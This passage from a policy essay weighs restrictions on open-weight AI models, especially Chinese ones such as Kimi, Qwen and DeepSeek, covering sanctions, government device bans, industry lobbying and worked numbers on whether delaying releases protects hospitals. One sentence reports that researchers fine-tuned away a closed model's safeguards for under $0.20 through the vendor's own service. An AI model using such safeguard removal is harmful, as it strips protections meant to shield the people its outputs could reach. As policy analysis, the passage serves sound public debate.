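Officials would have to decide when a model built on a Chinese one stops counting as Chinese. Anysphere, an American company, built the Composer 2 model for its programming tool Cursor on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. The same question would arise for a volunteer who fine-tunes Qwen. If every model derived from a Chinese one counted, the rule would affect much of the open-source community, which often starts from Chinese weights.

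Sanctions would be harsher. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese AI companies that had stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. By late November the government hadn't punished any of them. Sanctions could stop an American company from paying Moonshot for access to Kimi. They might not stop someone from downloading Kimi's weights for free, since weights might fall under the exception for "informational materials" in American sanctions law. A cautious university might avoid the weights anyway.

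If the threat of sanctions reduced distillation, it would slow open developers everywhere, because American volunteers use the resulting models too. This would lower s in the six-month example.

Many governments have also limited Chinese AI on their own devices. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices, and Australia banned it from federal government systems. These bans mainly respond to the risk that DeepSeek's app will send data to China. Running downloaded weights on an isolated computer avoids that risk, but a ban may still apply, depending on its wording. None of these bans stops private citizens from using the models. American agencies haven't avoided Chinese AI completely. Reuters found in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

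Congress is investigating private use as well. Two Republican House committee chairs sent letters to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash about their use of Chinese models.

Industry groups have opposed limits on access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes two joint statements issued after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models. The first argued that safeguards should depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, instead of on whether its developer published it. In the second, a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates weak points that outsiders can't inspect.

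Several of these companies profit when people run open models, so they have an interest in the outcome. Closed developers have the opposite interest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that by 27 July Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that hadn't signed an open letter supporting open weights.

### Could restricting open weights reduce safety?

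Gomes thinks restrictions on open weights can reduce safety by driving people to AI that nobody supervises. Countries with little computing power would lose the most. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. Many other countries must either adapt a downloaded model or send data abroad.

He also thinks that restricting weights misses part of the danger, because customers can fine-tune away a closed model's safeguards too. Researchers did this for less than $0.20 using OpenAI's own service, although OpenAI could at least suspend such customers.

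Gomes accepts some restrictions. He expects more people to stay within a supervised system if governments subsidise their access to monitored cloud services. He would prefer to leave weights widely available and build checks into the chips that run them. His evidence shows that some people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions fail to reduce total misuse.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a delay may be worth having even if it leaks. Suppose 100 criminal groups would use a new model against hospitals as soon as they could get it, and hospitals need six months to prepare. If the developer publishes the weights at once, hospitals face 100 × 6 = 600 group-months of attacks. If a restriction holds back 80 of the groups for six months and the hospitals prepare during that time, they face only 20 × 6 = 120. (These numbers are invented too.)

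The benefit disappears if the restriction also delays the hospitals. If they can't begin their six months of preparation until the restriction ends, the 20 groups that evaded it have 12 months to attack and the other 80 have six. The total is 20 × 12 + 80 × 6 = 720 group-months, which is worse than under immediate publication.

Goertzel and Pitt noted in 2012 that terrorists rarely used dangerous knowledge that was already public, because few of them had the skill to turn it into working technology. While that skill is scarce, publishing dangerous research adds few attackers, so delaying publication achieves little. But a model that can write a working attack for $1,000 supplies much of the missing skill, which makes the case for a delay stronger than it was in 2012.

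A restriction works best when defenders get the model before attackers do. Many of these defenders are volunteers who maintain open-source software that hospitals and companies rely on. If a scheme gave early access only to large companies, these volunteers would have to fix their code after attackers already had the model.
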